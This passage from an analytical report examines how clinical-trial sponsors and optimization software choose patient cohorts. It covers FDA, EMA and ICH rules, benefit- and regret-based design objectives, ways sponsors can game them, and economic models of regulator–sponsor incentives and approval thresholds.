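The FDA's own AI policy has also been uncertain. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the agency's chief AI officer had left, and that some people feared a lack of clear guidance. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Sponsors should probably not treat the January 2025 framework as settled, and even a final version would be non-binding.

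The agency has also proposed a pilot program to evaluate how AI could improve early-phase trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that industry and academic commenters asked for clearer objectives, specific metrics and a governance structure. The choice of metrics will matter because if the pilot counted only faster or more successful trials, it would reward AI systems for the same thing as the heart-failure program.

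### European and international rules

European law addresses the choice of patients more directly. The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation requires authorities assessing a proposed trial to consider whether its participants represent the population to be treated. If they don't, the sponsor has to explain why before the trial starts. The regulation doesn't forbid enrichment, and a sponsor could presumably answer that a narrow cohort makes the effect easier to detect.

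The EMA's guideline on subgroups, adopted in 2019, is more useful against searches for subgroups after a trial. It distinguishes three situations. If a trial succeeds convincingly, regulators check whether the benefit is consistent across different kinds of patients. If the overall result is significant but the balance of benefit and risk is doubtful, they may consider whether a subgroup has a better balance. If the trial fails, a promising subgroup, such as the slow progressors in the lanabecestat trial, will usually need to be tested in a new trial. In judging a subgroup, the EMA looks for a plausible biological reason and for the same finding in other data. Both are sensible checks on the winner's curse.

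The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, addresses a related problem in its E9(R1) addendum. The ICH asks sponsors to define the estimand, the exact treatment effect a trial is meant to estimate. A full definition includes the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the statistic that compares the groups and how to handle events such as stopping the drug early.

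For the heart-failure trial, the sponsor would have to state that it was estimating the effect in patients who were under 70, had healthy kidneys and had recently been in hospital, among other criteria. A reviewer could then more easily see how much these patients differ from the target population, but the sponsor could still keep the same trial population. "The effect in group A" is a valid estimand, and a trial in group A alone can estimate it well.

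A newer ICH guideline, E20, released in draft in mid-2025, covers adaptive trials, including those that narrow their population partway through. PolicyRisk's *FDA Guides Flexible Drug Trial Designs for Efficiency* (2025) reports that the FDA published draft guidance on adaptive designs that September. Like the FDA's enrichment guidance, E20 emphasizes planning changes in advance, limiting false conclusions and estimating effects reliably. These principles would help with a program like the one Oikonomou and colleagues simulated, which changes enrollment as results come in, but they are much less relevant to one that finishes its search before the trial begins.

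### One pivotal trial

The FDA's move to a single pivotal trial as the default makes the choice of cohort more important, because there may be no second trial with different patients. For sodium oxybate, the FDA had a conventional trial that tested whether the drug helped people who were just starting it, as well as the small withdrawal trial in long-term users.

Under the new default, laboratory work can replace a second trial, but it may show nothing about the patients the pivotal trial excluded.

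On the other hand, requiring only one successful trial makes a broad trial less risky. With 84 patients per arm, a trial has a 90% chance of success in group A and about a 30% chance in unselected patients. If the FDA required two successful trials of that size, the chances would be 81% and 9%, so enrichment would make approval nine times as likely. If the sponsor instead put the 336 patients from both trials into one, the chances would be over 99% and about 52%, so enrichment would less than double the chance of success.

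A sponsor could spend the saving on a more representative trial. The single unselected trial with a 90% chance of success needs 868 patients, and two would need 1,736. But a sponsor that cares only about approval odds would still choose group A, and under the one-trial default it would have less need to study anyone else. The policy therefore makes the choice of cohort matter more, even though it weakens the statistical case for a narrow one.

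The policy remains in place after the departure of Makary, who helped announce it. Reviewers can ask for a second trial if they find the first unconvincing. Cohort choice will depend a good deal on whether they consider a narrow population a reason to ask for a second trial.

### Gaming routes the rules close and leave open

The rules are strictest about selection that uses the trial's own results. A sponsor can't rescue a failed trial by dropping patients who took their pills irregularly, or present the best of many subgroups as the only one it planned to test. It also can't narrow enrollment mid-trial without a plan and suitable error control. In noninferiority trials, reviewers can check whether the choice of patients makes the existing drug seem weak, although the advice on this is non-binding.

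Regulators place few restrictions on searches for eligibility criteria that are completed before the trial. Reviewers see the criteria the sponsor chose, but the FDA does not ask in its enrichment guidance for the sponsor to report the cohorts its software rejected or the score used to rank them. Reviewers may therefore be unable to tell whether a broader cohort would have had almost the same chance of success.

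Reviewing exclusions one at a time also works better for protocols written by people than for those written by an optimizer. A program that isn't allowed to set an age limit can require a good walking speed, few regular medicines and a low predicted risk of death. Each criterion might have a reasonable medical justification, but together they would exclude most people over 80. Twelve unrelated criteria that each remove 5% of patients would together exclude 46%, and a sponsor could defend each one as a minor restriction.

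## Objectives that reward patient benefit

A program would choose all twelve of those exclusions because they raised its score. A sponsor could change the score instead of defending each exclusion. Statisticians have long known how to design trials around a utility, a number for how good each possible result would be. Yet according to *Calibration of clinical trial sample size based on design utility* (2026), no such measure is routinely used for pivotal trials. *A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement* (2026) describes enrichment designs as largely motivated by power, and notes that a different objective can substantially change how an adaptive trial adjusts its enrollment.

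*Probability of Success under Population Shift for Phase III Trial Planning* (2026) adjusts forecasts of trial success for differences between Phase II and Phase III patients, but the adjusted forecast still doesn't depend on what happens to the 80-year-old.

### Scoring the health that follows a trial

Klein and colleagues propose an objective called Post-Trial Mean Benefit. If the trial succeeds, the design's score is the average health of the target population when doctors follow the treatment policy that the trial's data support. If the trial fails, the score is the average health under usual care. In symbols:

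maximize E[S × V(π) + (1 − S) × V(usual care)], subject to P(S = 1 | τ ≤ 0) ≤ ε

S is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. The policy π specifies which patients get the drug, V is the average outcome in the target population, and E averages over the possible trial results. The limit on false positives is the same as in the conventional objective, so a sponsor can't raise its score by using a weaker test.

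Usual care is equally good whichever design the sponsor picks, so subtracting its value doesn't change the ranking of designs and gives E[S × (V(π) − V(usual care))]. This resembles the earlier formula for health gained, except that the share of each group taking the drug now depends on what the trial finds instead of being fixed in advance. Leaving out group B therefore doesn't reduce the expected benefit if the right treatment for them is already clear, but may reduce it greatly if it isn't.

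The formula assumes that doctors follow the policy, but they did not do so with spironolactone. For a realistic score, a sponsor should replace π with the prescribing it expects. V also has to include side effects and other burdens, or the program will recommend a drug to anyone it helps at all.

An average can hide a group that does badly. Klein and colleagues' second objective, Post-Trial Fairness, calculates the same score separately for each of several listed groups, such as sexes or ethnic groups, and keeps only the lowest:

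maximize the minimum over groups g of E[S × V_g(π) + (1 − S) × V_g(usual care)]

This protects the worst-off group, but it measures each group's health rather than how much the drug changes it. Suppose half the patients in one group survive whatever they take, while a bad policy cuts survival in another group from 90% to 60%. The fairness score stays at 50%. Scoring each group's gain would catch that harm. But at a treatment burden of 0.25 standard deviations (SD), group B does best by avoiding the drug and gaining nothing, so the minimum gain could never rise above zero, however much group A gained. The minimum gain would work better as a rule that no group may lose than as something to maximize.

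### Randomizing first, then recruiting for information

Klein and colleagues consider both objectives too hard to maximize exactly, because the policy depends on data that the trial has not yet collected. They propose a two-stage design called Randomize First Augment Next as an approximation.

The first stage is an ordinary randomized trial, and only its patients count in the significance test. In the second stage, a model predicts how each available patient would do on either treatment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The investigators enroll the next batch from the patients whose predictions are most uncertain, observe their outcomes, refit the model and repeat. The final policy is to give the drug to everyone whose predicted effect is positive.

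"Least certain" can mean several things. In one version, the program selects patients for whom it is unclear whether the drug helps or harms. This is sensible because doctors don't need a precise estimate of a benefit that is obviously large. After a first stage in groups A and B, such a program would probably fill most of its remaining places from group B.

The second stage uses patients who could have added power to the test. If the 868-patient trial of groups A and B used only half of its patients in the first stage, its chance of success would drop from 90% to about 63%.

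Klein and colleagues tested the design in simulations. Their invented data had one patient characteristic, and the groups that counted for fairness were roughly the tenth of patients at either extreme. For warfarin, they used records of patients whose doctors had already found the correct dose. They assigned each simulated participant to a low or high dose and counted a success if it matched the correct one. For COVID-19, they took 11,321 patients admitted to Brazilian hospitals and simulated a trial of antiviral drugs given on the first day. To make the drugs look promising, they removed some treated patients who had died. They used models to estimate how each patient would have fared on the other treatment.

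The table compares a conventional trial with the version that targets doubt about help or harm, with half of the patients in each stage.

| Data and trial size | Design | Trials that succeeded | Mean benefit | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 300 patients | Conventional | 100% | 3.09 | 0.55 |
| | Two-stage | 100% | 3.17 | 1.24 |
| Invented, 100 patients | Conventional | 100% | 3.07 | 0.36 |
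| | Two-stage | 85% | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Warfarin, 400 patients | Conventional | 100% | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| | Two-stage | 100% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| COVID-19, 400 patients | Conventional | 100% | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| | Two-stage | 88% | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The warfarin scores are the share of patients on the right dose, and the COVID-19 scores are the share who survived. The scores on the synthetic data have no natural unit.

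The two-stage design did better for the worst-off group in every case. It also raised mean benefit when the shorter first stage still had ample power. Otherwise, failed trials lost more benefit than the better policy added, and the mean fell below that of the conventional trial. Using early results to choose when to switch stages mostly fixed this in the 100-patient trials, where 95% succeeded and mean benefit matched the conventional trial's 3.07.

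A third design, which recruited by uncertainty almost from the start, shows why the randomized stage matters. In the 300-patient trials it found as good a policy as the two-stage design, but only 20% of those trials passed the test, so its mean benefit was just 1.43.

These results come from only five runs for warfarin and eight for COVID-19, so the 88% means that one trial in eight failed. The COVID-19 fairness scores are also too uncertain to separate the two designs. Nobody has run a real trial this way, and the simulations assume that investigators see each outcome immediately. Klein and colleagues advise against the design when outcomes take a long time, which would rule out a heart failure trial that counts deaths over 18 months. They also say that the patients available for enrollment must resemble the target population. If the sponsor has already excluded everyone over 70, the second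 stage can't enroll them.

Approval is also in doubt, because the first stage shows that the drug works on average, but the policy rests largely on the model. The experts in clinical pharmacology and drug development whom Klein and colleagues consulted found the design relevant and valid, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to put a model's recommendations on a drug's label.

In simpler trials, software can optimize for benefit more directly. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) treats the regulator's test as a fixed rule and trains a program on simulated trials judged by that rule. The test case was a two-stage trial of a drug that might help everyone or only marker-positive patients. The program's score was the drug's true benefit in whatever population it was approved for, minus the trial's cost. After less than four minutes of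 training, the program averaged 57.8 million euros, close to the best possible 58.0 million and about 10% more than the best trial without an interim decision.

A benefit objective also has to account for the approval rule. A program designed on the assumption that the regulator would weigh the evidence as the designer does ran no trial, so it earned nothing under the actual test.

### Limiting the worst mistake

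Post-Trial Mean Benefit requires assumptions about how large the drug's effects might be. In *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoid this by planning for the worst case. They define regret as the health lost when doctors base a treatment decision on imperfect trial data rather than the true effects. For each possible choice of whom to enroll, they find the true effects that would produce the highest average regret, then choose the enrollment that makes this maximum as low as possible.

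Doctors in their model decide separately for each group and treat it if its estimated effect is positive. The worst-case regret is then

0.17 × sum over groups of (share of target population × standard error of the group's estimated effect)

If a trial enrolls nobody from a group, the standard error of the estimated effect in that group is infinite, and so is the worst-case regret. Pure enrichment is therefore the worst choice under this objective, unless the sponsor can bound the effect in the excluded group.

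If outcomes vary equally in all groups, the sponsor minimizes the sum by enrolling each group in proportion to its share of the target population raised to the power 2/3. A group's standard error shrinks with the square root of its sample size, so the first few patients from a group give doctors more information than the next few. One more patient reduces regret by an amount proportional to share / n^(3/2), where n is the number already enrolled from that group. The best allocation makes this amount equal across groups, which gives the 2/3 rule. A group that makes up 10% of patients gets about 19% of the places, and group A, with 30%, gets about 36%.

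The right allocation changes if doctors must make a single decision for everyone, or if the aim is to protect the group with the most regret:

| How doctors decide | What the sponsor minimizes | Whom to enroll |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each group | Total regret | Share to the power 2/3 |
| Once for all patients | Total regret | In proportion to share |
| Separately for each group | Regret in the worst-off group | Equal numbers |

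The case for a representative sample is strongest in the second row. If doctors will use a single average to decide whether to treat everyone or no one, any mismatch between the trial and the target population can make that average wrong by an unlimited amount.

Hu and colleagues applied the rules to a large COVID-19 vaccine trial. They divided American adults into those aged 18 to 64 (83%) and those 65 or over (17%), and set the trial's size at 9,320 participants. The outcome combined severe COVID-19 with severe reactions to the injections, with each reaction counting as a small fraction of a COVID-19 case. Outcomes were expected to vary more among older people, which raised their share of the places.

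| Allocation rule | Aged 18–64 | Aged 65 or over | Worst-case total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 6,100 | 3,218 | 4.60 |
| In proportion to share | 7,734 | 1,584 | 4.94 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 2,068 | 7,250 | 6.23 |

Hu and colleagues measured regret in severe COVID-19 cases, or their equivalent in reactions, per 10,000 people. Doubling the number of older participants lowered regret by only 7% compared with a proportional sample. When they replaced the worst case with the rates the real trial reported, the minimax allocation did slightly better or slightly worse than the proportional one, depending on how much weight they gave to reactions.

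The weight given to a severe case relative to a reaction mattered much more than the allocation. The reported rates support vaccinating older people whether one severe case is as bad as 40 reactions or 200, but they support vaccinating younger adults only if a case is as bad as more than about 63 reactions.

Choosing a total number of patients by minimax regret is harder than dividing them between groups. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) finds that the method gives no useful answer unless someone sets limits on the possible size of the effect or the variation in outcomes, and that the recommended number of patients can depend heavily on those limits.

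### Quotas, precision targets and penalties

A sponsor could keep approval odds as the objective and add a constraint, the simplest being a minimum number of marker-negative patients. A small quota makes reweighting possible but provides little evidence about whether the drug helps these patients. A program that maximizes approval odds will also tend to fill the quota with the marker-negative patients most likely to respond. In the heart-failure trial, these might be people whose protein level is just under the cutoff. Investigators can prevent this by filling the quota at random from everyone who fails the marker test.

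A precision target ensures that each group has enough patients for a usable estimate. If the sponsor wants the 95% confidence interval in each group to extend no more than 0.2 SD either side of the estimate, it needs 2 × (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 192 patients per arm in every group. Four groups would require 768 per arm. A group that makes up 2% of patients needs as many participants as one that makes up 70%, so rare groups become very expensive to recruit. The target also gives all uncertainty equal weight, even where no plausible result would change anyone's treatment.

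Another option is to subtract a penalty for distance from the target population:

score = approval odds − λ × distance

In the 168-patient trial, distance is group A's share of enrollment minus its 30% share of the target population. If the penalty weight λ is below about 0.46, the program still enrolls only group A. If λ is above about 1.0, it enrolls a representative sample, and between those values it enrolls an intermediate mix. The data do not determine which λ is right. The penalty, like a diversity target, works only if it covers characteristics that change the drug's effect.

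Distance can help choose where to run a trial. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) picks the sites that minimize worst-case regret elsewhere. It considers only deliberate choices, but acknowledges the widespread view that picking sites at random is better for external validity.

A representative sample can be bad for patients if the trial is small. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, study pilot trials that must reach statistical significance before a larger trial can follow. They prove that with a small enough budget, the pilot that produces the most eventual benefit enrolls only one kind of participant. With a very large budget, the best pilot is representative. In an example based on a school program, enrolling only the most promising schools was best for pilots with fewer than 323 students.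 With more than 823 students, a representative sample did better than enrolling only those schools.

The reason is the same as for the 168-patient trial of groups A and B: a small representative trial will probably miss a real effect. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld's result doesn't justify choosing participants by the chance of success, though. For small pilots, they give each kind of participant an index and enroll whichever kind scores highest. When the goal is to pass the first test, the index is

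expected effect / √(cost of recruiting one participant)

When the goal is eventual patient benefit, a group's index also rises with how well the effect in that group predicts the effect in the target population. Both goals lead to a narrow pilot, but the two pilots may enroll different people.

A sponsor could also maximize approval odds subject to a minimum expected benefit. Iqbal and Rainforth mention a recent proposal for such a minimum when discussing whether a designer can steer a decision maker into harm. If a regulator sees all the data and makes the best decision given its own beliefs and aims, no trial can leave it worse off on average than having no trial. But the designer can still pick a trial from which the regulator learns less than it would from another. Enrichment is an example, because the sponsor can disclose all its data and still have collected none on group B.

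The guarantee fails if the regulator follows a fixed rule. Suppose it approves a drug for everyone whenever the average effect is significant, and the burden is 0.25 SD. With 168 unselected patients, the drug has about a 30% chance of approval, and the expected loss is 0.009 SD per person with the disease. A trial with 868 patients is more informative, but it raises the chance of approval to 90% and the expected loss to 0.027 SD. A floor on benefit would block both trials if the sponsor estimated the benefit honestly.

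### Groups A and B with a stratified trial

A fairly simple trial can achieve most of the benefit for groups A and B. The sponsor enrolls 84 patients per arm from group A, as before, and adds 200 per arm from group B. If the drug succeeds in group A, the label covers that group, and it also covers group B if the estimated effect in those patients exceeds the burden c. If the drug fails in group A, nobody gets it.

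The chance of success in group A is 90%. The standard error of the estimate in group B is √(2/200), or 0.1 SD, and the true effect is 0.1 SD. With c at 0.25, the estimate has to be 1.5 standard errors too high for the label to include group B, which happens 7% of the time. With c at 0.05, it only has to avoid being more than half a standard error too low, which happens 69% of the time. If q is this probability, the expected net benefit per person with the disease is

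0.9 × [0.3 × (0.5 − c) + 0.7 × q × (0.1 − c)]

For c = 0.25, this is 0.9 × (0.075 − 0.007), or about 0.061. For c = 0.05, it is 0.9 × (0.135 + 0.024), or about 0.143. A sponsor that knew the true effects could get 0.068 in the first case by treating only group A, and 0.153 in the second by treating everyone. The stratified trial comes close to both values without requiring anyone to know in advance whether group B should take the drug.

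Both the number of group B patients and the rule for labelling them affect the result:

| Group B patients per arm | Group B is on the label if | Net benefit, c = 0.05 | Net benefit, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Estimate is above c | 0.143 | 0.061 |
| 50 | Estimate is above c | 0.140 | 0.046 |
| 200 | Effect is significant | 0.127 | 0.052 |

Requiring a significant effect in group B is worse than the more flexible rule at both burdens. At the low burden, it usually keeps a useful drug from group B, because the trial has only a 17% chance of detecting the effect in that group. At the high burden, it is too lenient, because an estimate of 0.2 SD is significant but doesn't justify the burden. A regulator might still dislike the flexible rule because, if the drug did nothing for group B and c was 0.05, a successful trial would put group B on the label 31% of the time. The regulator could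 demand a wider margin, but that would deny group B the drug more often when it would help.

These figures leave out the cost of 400 more patients, which would be $20 million at the $50,000 per patient used in Ondra and colleagues' model. In that model's small market, the gain over approval for group A alone is worth about $22 million when c is 0.05, barely enough to cover that cost. When c is 0.25, enrolling the extra patients results in a small loss.

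But that comparison assumes the effect in group B is known to be 0.1 SD, which would leave no reason to study them. Suppose instead that the effect is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 SD, and c is 0.25. Testing and treating only group A still gives 0.068. Testing only group A and then treating everyone gives an average of about 0.10. The stratified trial gives about 0.14, because group B usually ends up on the label when they benefit and off it when they don't.

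Finding the additional patients should be easy, because about 392 of the 560 people whom the sponsor screens for group A belong to group B. The stratified trial enrolls nearly everyone it screens, so its mix of patients matches the target population almost exactly. If the sponsor enrolled the same 568 people but ignored the marker, its chance of a significant average effect would be about 75%. The 2/3 rule would shift 38 places from group B to group A but reduce worst-case regret by only about 1%.

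### Gaming the new objectives

Any of these objectives gives a program new ways to score well without helping patients. The easiest is probably to redefine the target population. With c at 0.25, approval for group A alone scores 0.068 if the target is everyone with the disease, but 0.225 if the sponsor declares group A the target. This can happen without bad intent. In the forecasting method that corrects for population shift, for instance, the target is the population of the Phase III trial, so narrowing the trial narrows the target too.

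Someone other than the sponsor should define the target population before the search begins, using disease registries or health records, and include everyone with the condition. That person should also choose the groups for any fairness score, including medical groups such as patients with poor kidney function. Records miss people whom doctors never diagnosed, so even a definition made in good faith will be somewhat too narrow.

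Optimistic assumptions about the drug are harder to guard against. Mean benefit is an average over possible effects, so it depends on the prior someone chooses. If the sponsor assumes that group B responds exactly like group A, then a trial in group A followed by a label for everyone appears to gain 0.225 at the higher burden, when it actually loses 0.027. A sponsor that was certain the drug did nothing for group B would also leave them out. Certainty in either direction makes evidence about group B look worthless, so a sponsor that wants a small trial can justify one by assuming enough certainty about how group B responds.

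Reviewers could require scores under several published priors, including a skeptical one, and judge the design by its lowest score. In a simulated trial of 100 people, Hu and colleagues optimized enrollment on the assumption that two groups would respond very similarly. Expected regret rose sharply when they evaluated that enrollment plan under the least favourable prior. But Tu and Renfro report that a later adaptive design by Ondra and colleagues performed well even with a wrong prior, as long as the marker was common enough. Minimax regret removes the prior but may still need limits on the possible effects, which an interested party can also choose. When there are no data on a group, there is no known way to tell a reasonable prior from a convenient one.

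A sponsor can also choose an outcome that makes the drug look better than it is. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats increased deaths, so an objective based on extra heartbeats would have rated them highly. The best protection is to score outcomes that directly affect patients, such as death, time in hospital and the ability to manage daily life, and to subtract side effects in the same formula.

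Doing so requires weights, and the vaccine example shows how much the recommendation depends on them. Patients can help set the weights before the search, and the sponsor can report the weight at which the recommendation changes, such as 63 reactions per severe case in that example. But people reasonably disagree about these trade-offs, and no calculation will settle them. A sponsor that may choose any weight in a defensible range can often choose one that gives the answer it prefers.

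The last problem is that the winner's curse also affects estimates of patient benefit when the same model is used to choose a policy and score it. Suppose a drug's net benefit is exactly zero in every group, and the model's estimate for each group has a standard error of 0.1 SD. If the policy treats every group with a positive estimate, the estimated gain will average about 0.04 SD per person, even though the real gain is zero.

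Klein and colleagues could avoid this in their simulations because they scored policies on separate patients whose outcomes under both treatments they knew or had simulated. A sponsor never has such data. It can instead fix the policy and have an independent group test it on randomized patients whose data played no part in the search. This works only if the trial keeps randomizing. In the two-stage design shown in the table, the second stage gives each patient whichever treatment the current policy recommends, so those patients provide no randomized check on the policy. Klein and colleagues also describe a version that assigns treatment at random in the second stage. It scored about as well on the warfarin data and would be much easier to audit.

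Testing the policy on held-out patients can't show how well it works for people the entry criteria excluded. The estimated benefit of treating or not treating those people comes entirely from the model, and no scoring method can fix that unless the trial enrolls some of them.

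## Rules, payments and checks that would make sponsors use a better objective

A sponsor has little reason to enroll patients who don't raise its chance of approval. In the stratified trial of groups A and B, the 400 patients from group B would cost about $20 million, and the sponsor already has a 90% chance of success without them. It will usually pay for them only if a regulator or an insurer makes the narrower trial less profitable.

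### When the sponsor chooses the sample

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models the choice of trial patients as a game between a sponsor that knows something about which patients respond and a regulator that knows the sponsor has this information.

In a simplified version, half of all patients live in Milan and half in Copenhagen. In each city the drug works either for everyone (an effect of 1) or for nobody (an effect of 0), with equal probability. The sponsor privately learns the effect in one city, perhaps from a small pilot study. If the drug works there, the sponsor runs the trial in that city. Otherwise it runs the trial in the other one. The regulator sees the result and approves the drug for both cities or for neither. Approval is worth the average effect across the two cities minus k, the smallest average benefit that would justify it, so a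 demanding regulator has a high k.

If the sponsor picked the city at random, a successful trial would imply an expected average effect of 0.75, and a failed one 0.25. When it picks the city using what it knows, the trial succeeds three times in four instead of half the time. A success is then weaker evidence, with an expected average effect of 0.67, but a failure means the drug works in neither city, because the sponsor only moves to the second city when the drug doesn't work in the first.

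| Benefit required (k) | Chance of approval, random city | Chance of approval, selected city | Regulator's score, random city | Regulator's score, selected city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 75% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 75% | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 75% | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0% | 0.025 | 0 |

Selection changes the trial's result only when the drug works in exactly one city and a random choice would have landed in the other. The average effect is then 0.5, so approving the drug is correct for a regulator that requires 0.4 and a mistake for one that requires 0.6. Without selection, the most lenient regulator in the table would approve every drug. It gains from selection because a failed trial then proves that the drug is useless.

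At k = 0.7 the regulator no longer believes any success, because 0.67 is too low, so it rejects every drug. Both sides would gain if the sponsor could bind itself to choose the city at random. A promise is not enough, because a sponsor that the regulator trusts can raise its chance of approval from 50% to 75% by breaking its word. Di Tillio and colleagues therefore see a case for strict procedures that prevent selection, or for the sponsor committing not to look for the information. That commitment is hard to believe from a company that holds patient records and can search them cheaply.

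Both sides want the commitment only when k is between about 0.67 and 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.67, the sponsor gains from selection and the regulator loses, so a rule would have to require representative sampling.

The FDA can read a trial's entry criteria, but this is of limited help. In the game, the regulator learns nothing from knowing that the trial took place in Milan, because it doesn't know which city the sponsor had information about.

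Di Tillio and colleagues also describe a real case in which favourable sites came first. A company ran 111 randomized trials of an energy-saving program with American utilities, covering more than 8 million people. The early trials tended to be in places where the program saved the most, and savings declined at later sites, so the early results were not representative despite the huge sample.

*Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) gives a more general analysis, in which someone collects many results and presents only the highest. Whether this helps or harms the decision maker depends on how the results vary. It helps when the random variation follows a bell curve, roughly because the higher of two such results varies about 17% less than a single result, and the decision maker can subtract the expected exaggeration. A 2018 draft of the paper gives exponential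 variation, which has a long upper tail, as a case where selection harms the decision maker. The higher of two results then varies about 12% more than a single result.

To make the subtraction, the decision maker must know how many results there were to choose from, and the draft reports that uncertainty about this number tends to be harmful. A regulator reviewing a cohort that software picked from thousands doesn't know the number unless the sponsor discloses the search.

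### How people play the game

In theory, a demanding regulator punishes selection by refusing to approve. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested this in an experiment with 54 paid participants in Montreal. Two bins represented the two cities, with red balls for patients who benefit and blue balls for those who don't. Participants playing the sponsor chose which bin to reveal. In some rounds, they secretly learned the colour in one bin before choosing. Participants playing the regulator then decided whether to accept the pair of bins or keep a fixed payment, which served as k.

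The sponsors behaved much as predicted, selecting in their own favour 84% of the time, but the regulators did not. With k at 0.7, regulators should have accepted every success when the sponsor had no secret information and none when it did, but they accepted 51% and 46% respectively. As a result, selection raised the sponsor's average chance of acceptance from 29% to 34%, although theory predicted it would fall to zero.

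Another group of regulators played against a computer that always selected. Their acceptance rate after a success fell further, from 65% to 46%, which suggests that people discount a favourable result more when they are sure it was selected. The evidence is fairly weak, since acceptance rates mostly did not differ significantly between human and computer sponsors.

FDA reviewers are experts and have far more information than the experiment's participants, who saw a coloured ball. But if reviewers underreact to selection even half as much as the participants did, a sponsor has no reason to bind itself voluntarily.

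### Significance thresholds for self-interested sponsors

Another group of economists and statisticians have asked how strict an approval test should be when companies run trials for profit. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that a regulator can keep out companies whose drugs it would not want by setting the test's false-positive rate at

cost of the trial / company's profit from approval

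*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with a $10 million trial and a test that passes 5% of ineffective drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work can expect 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million, from a trial that costs twice as much, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return is $50 million, for an average profit of $40 million. The formula gives a threshold of 10% for the first drug and 1% for the second.

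The false-positive rate in the second case understates the problem, because the prospect of profit draws more ineffective drugs into trials. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and trials had an 80% chance of detecting each effective drug, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

The same calculation shows what the FDA's move to a single pivotal trial does to incentives. Bates and colleagues assume that a Phase III program costs $50 million. The profit at which a company could break even by testing a placebo is then as follows:

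| Standard of evidence | Chance that a placebo passes | Break-even profit |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant at 5% | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial, significant at 1% | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| One trial, significant at 5% | 2.5% | $2 billion |
| Two trials, either one significant at 5% | 4.94% | about $1 billion |

Few drugs earn $80 billion, but many earn $2 billion. The single trial may also cost less than $50 million, which would lower the break-even point further. In practice, the FDA uses judgement and has often asked for more than a barely significant result. Bates and colleagues cite a finding that for every drug approved on one pivotal trial from 2012 to 2016, excluding cancer and rare-disease drugs, the trial's p-value was below 0.005. If reviewers keep to that threshold, the break-even profit is about $20 billion.

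Tetenov's formula gives a threshold of about 15% for an average Phase III trial, which is looser than the present one and deters only companies that are sure their drug is useless. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) proposes a quarter of that level, about 4%. A company enters only if it thinks its chance of approval is at least the cost divided by the profit. If useless drugs pass at a quarter of that rate, they can make up at most a quarter of approvals, provided that companies judge their chances correctly.

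These thresholds would do little by themselves to widen a cohort, because they deter bluffing, and a sponsor whose drug works in group A isn't bluffing about those patients. A stricter threshold could even strengthen the incentive to enrol only group A. If the regulator cut the chance of a false positive from 2.5% to 1%, the chance of success for a trial with 84 patients per arm would fall from 90% to 82% in group A, and from about 30% to 18% in unselected patients. Enrichment would then make success four and a half times as likely, up from three times.

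In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026) ask how much stricter the test should be when a company seeks approval for several groups of patients. If each additional group adds its full share of the trial's cost, no correction is necessary, since the company pays for every extra chance of a lucky result. If the cost is the same however many groups it tests, the regulator should divide the error rate by the number of groups. Real trials fall between these cases. Using published trial costs, Viviano and colleagues calculate that a 5% threshold for one group should become 3.2% for each of two groups and 2.6% for each of three. A standard correction would give 2.5% and 1.7%, so their thresholds would make it somewhat easier to win approval from a stratified trial. Searching data the sponsor already holds costs almost nothing per extra group, so by this reasoning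 it should get the full correction.

A regulator could also grant market access in stages. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses a running score for the evidence that starts at 1. If the drug doesn't work, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 and at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Suppose the company pays $50 million to enter. The regulator could grant access to a $400 million market at a score of 20 and a further $6 billion market at 200. A useless drug would then earn at most 400/20 + 6,000/200, or $50 million, on average, no matter how the company decided when to stop. The second grant could depend on a separate score for the patients the first trial left out, which would give the company a strong reason to study them.

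*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a menu of tests at different prices, designed so that a company's choice reveals what it privately believes about its drug, which the regulator doesn't know in the game of the two cities.

All of these rules are proposals. The FDA doesn't tie its thresholds to expected profit, and doing so would be hard because companies would have an incentive to understate their expected sales.

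### Labels limited to the groups studied

Regulators can already take a simpler approach and approve a drug only for patients like those in the trial. In the game, if a success in one city led to approval for that city alone, the regulator's score under selective sampling at k = 0.6 would rise from 0.05 to 0.15. That is twice its score when the city is chosen at random and approval covers both. Selection would then help the regulator, because it finds the patients who respond, and the others wouldn't get the drug. At k = 0.2, the regulator would score slightly lower with the narrow label than with the broad one (0.30 against 0.35), because the drug is worth giving even to people with only a one-in-three chance of responding.

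Limiting the label to the kinds of patients enrolled also changes the sponsor's reward. If the sponsor selects patients, it has a 75% chance of winning the whole market with a broad label, but only half the market with a narrow one. A 75% chance of half the market is worth less than the 50% chance of the whole market that it would get with random sampling, so the broader trial can pay better, as in the model of Graf and colleagues.

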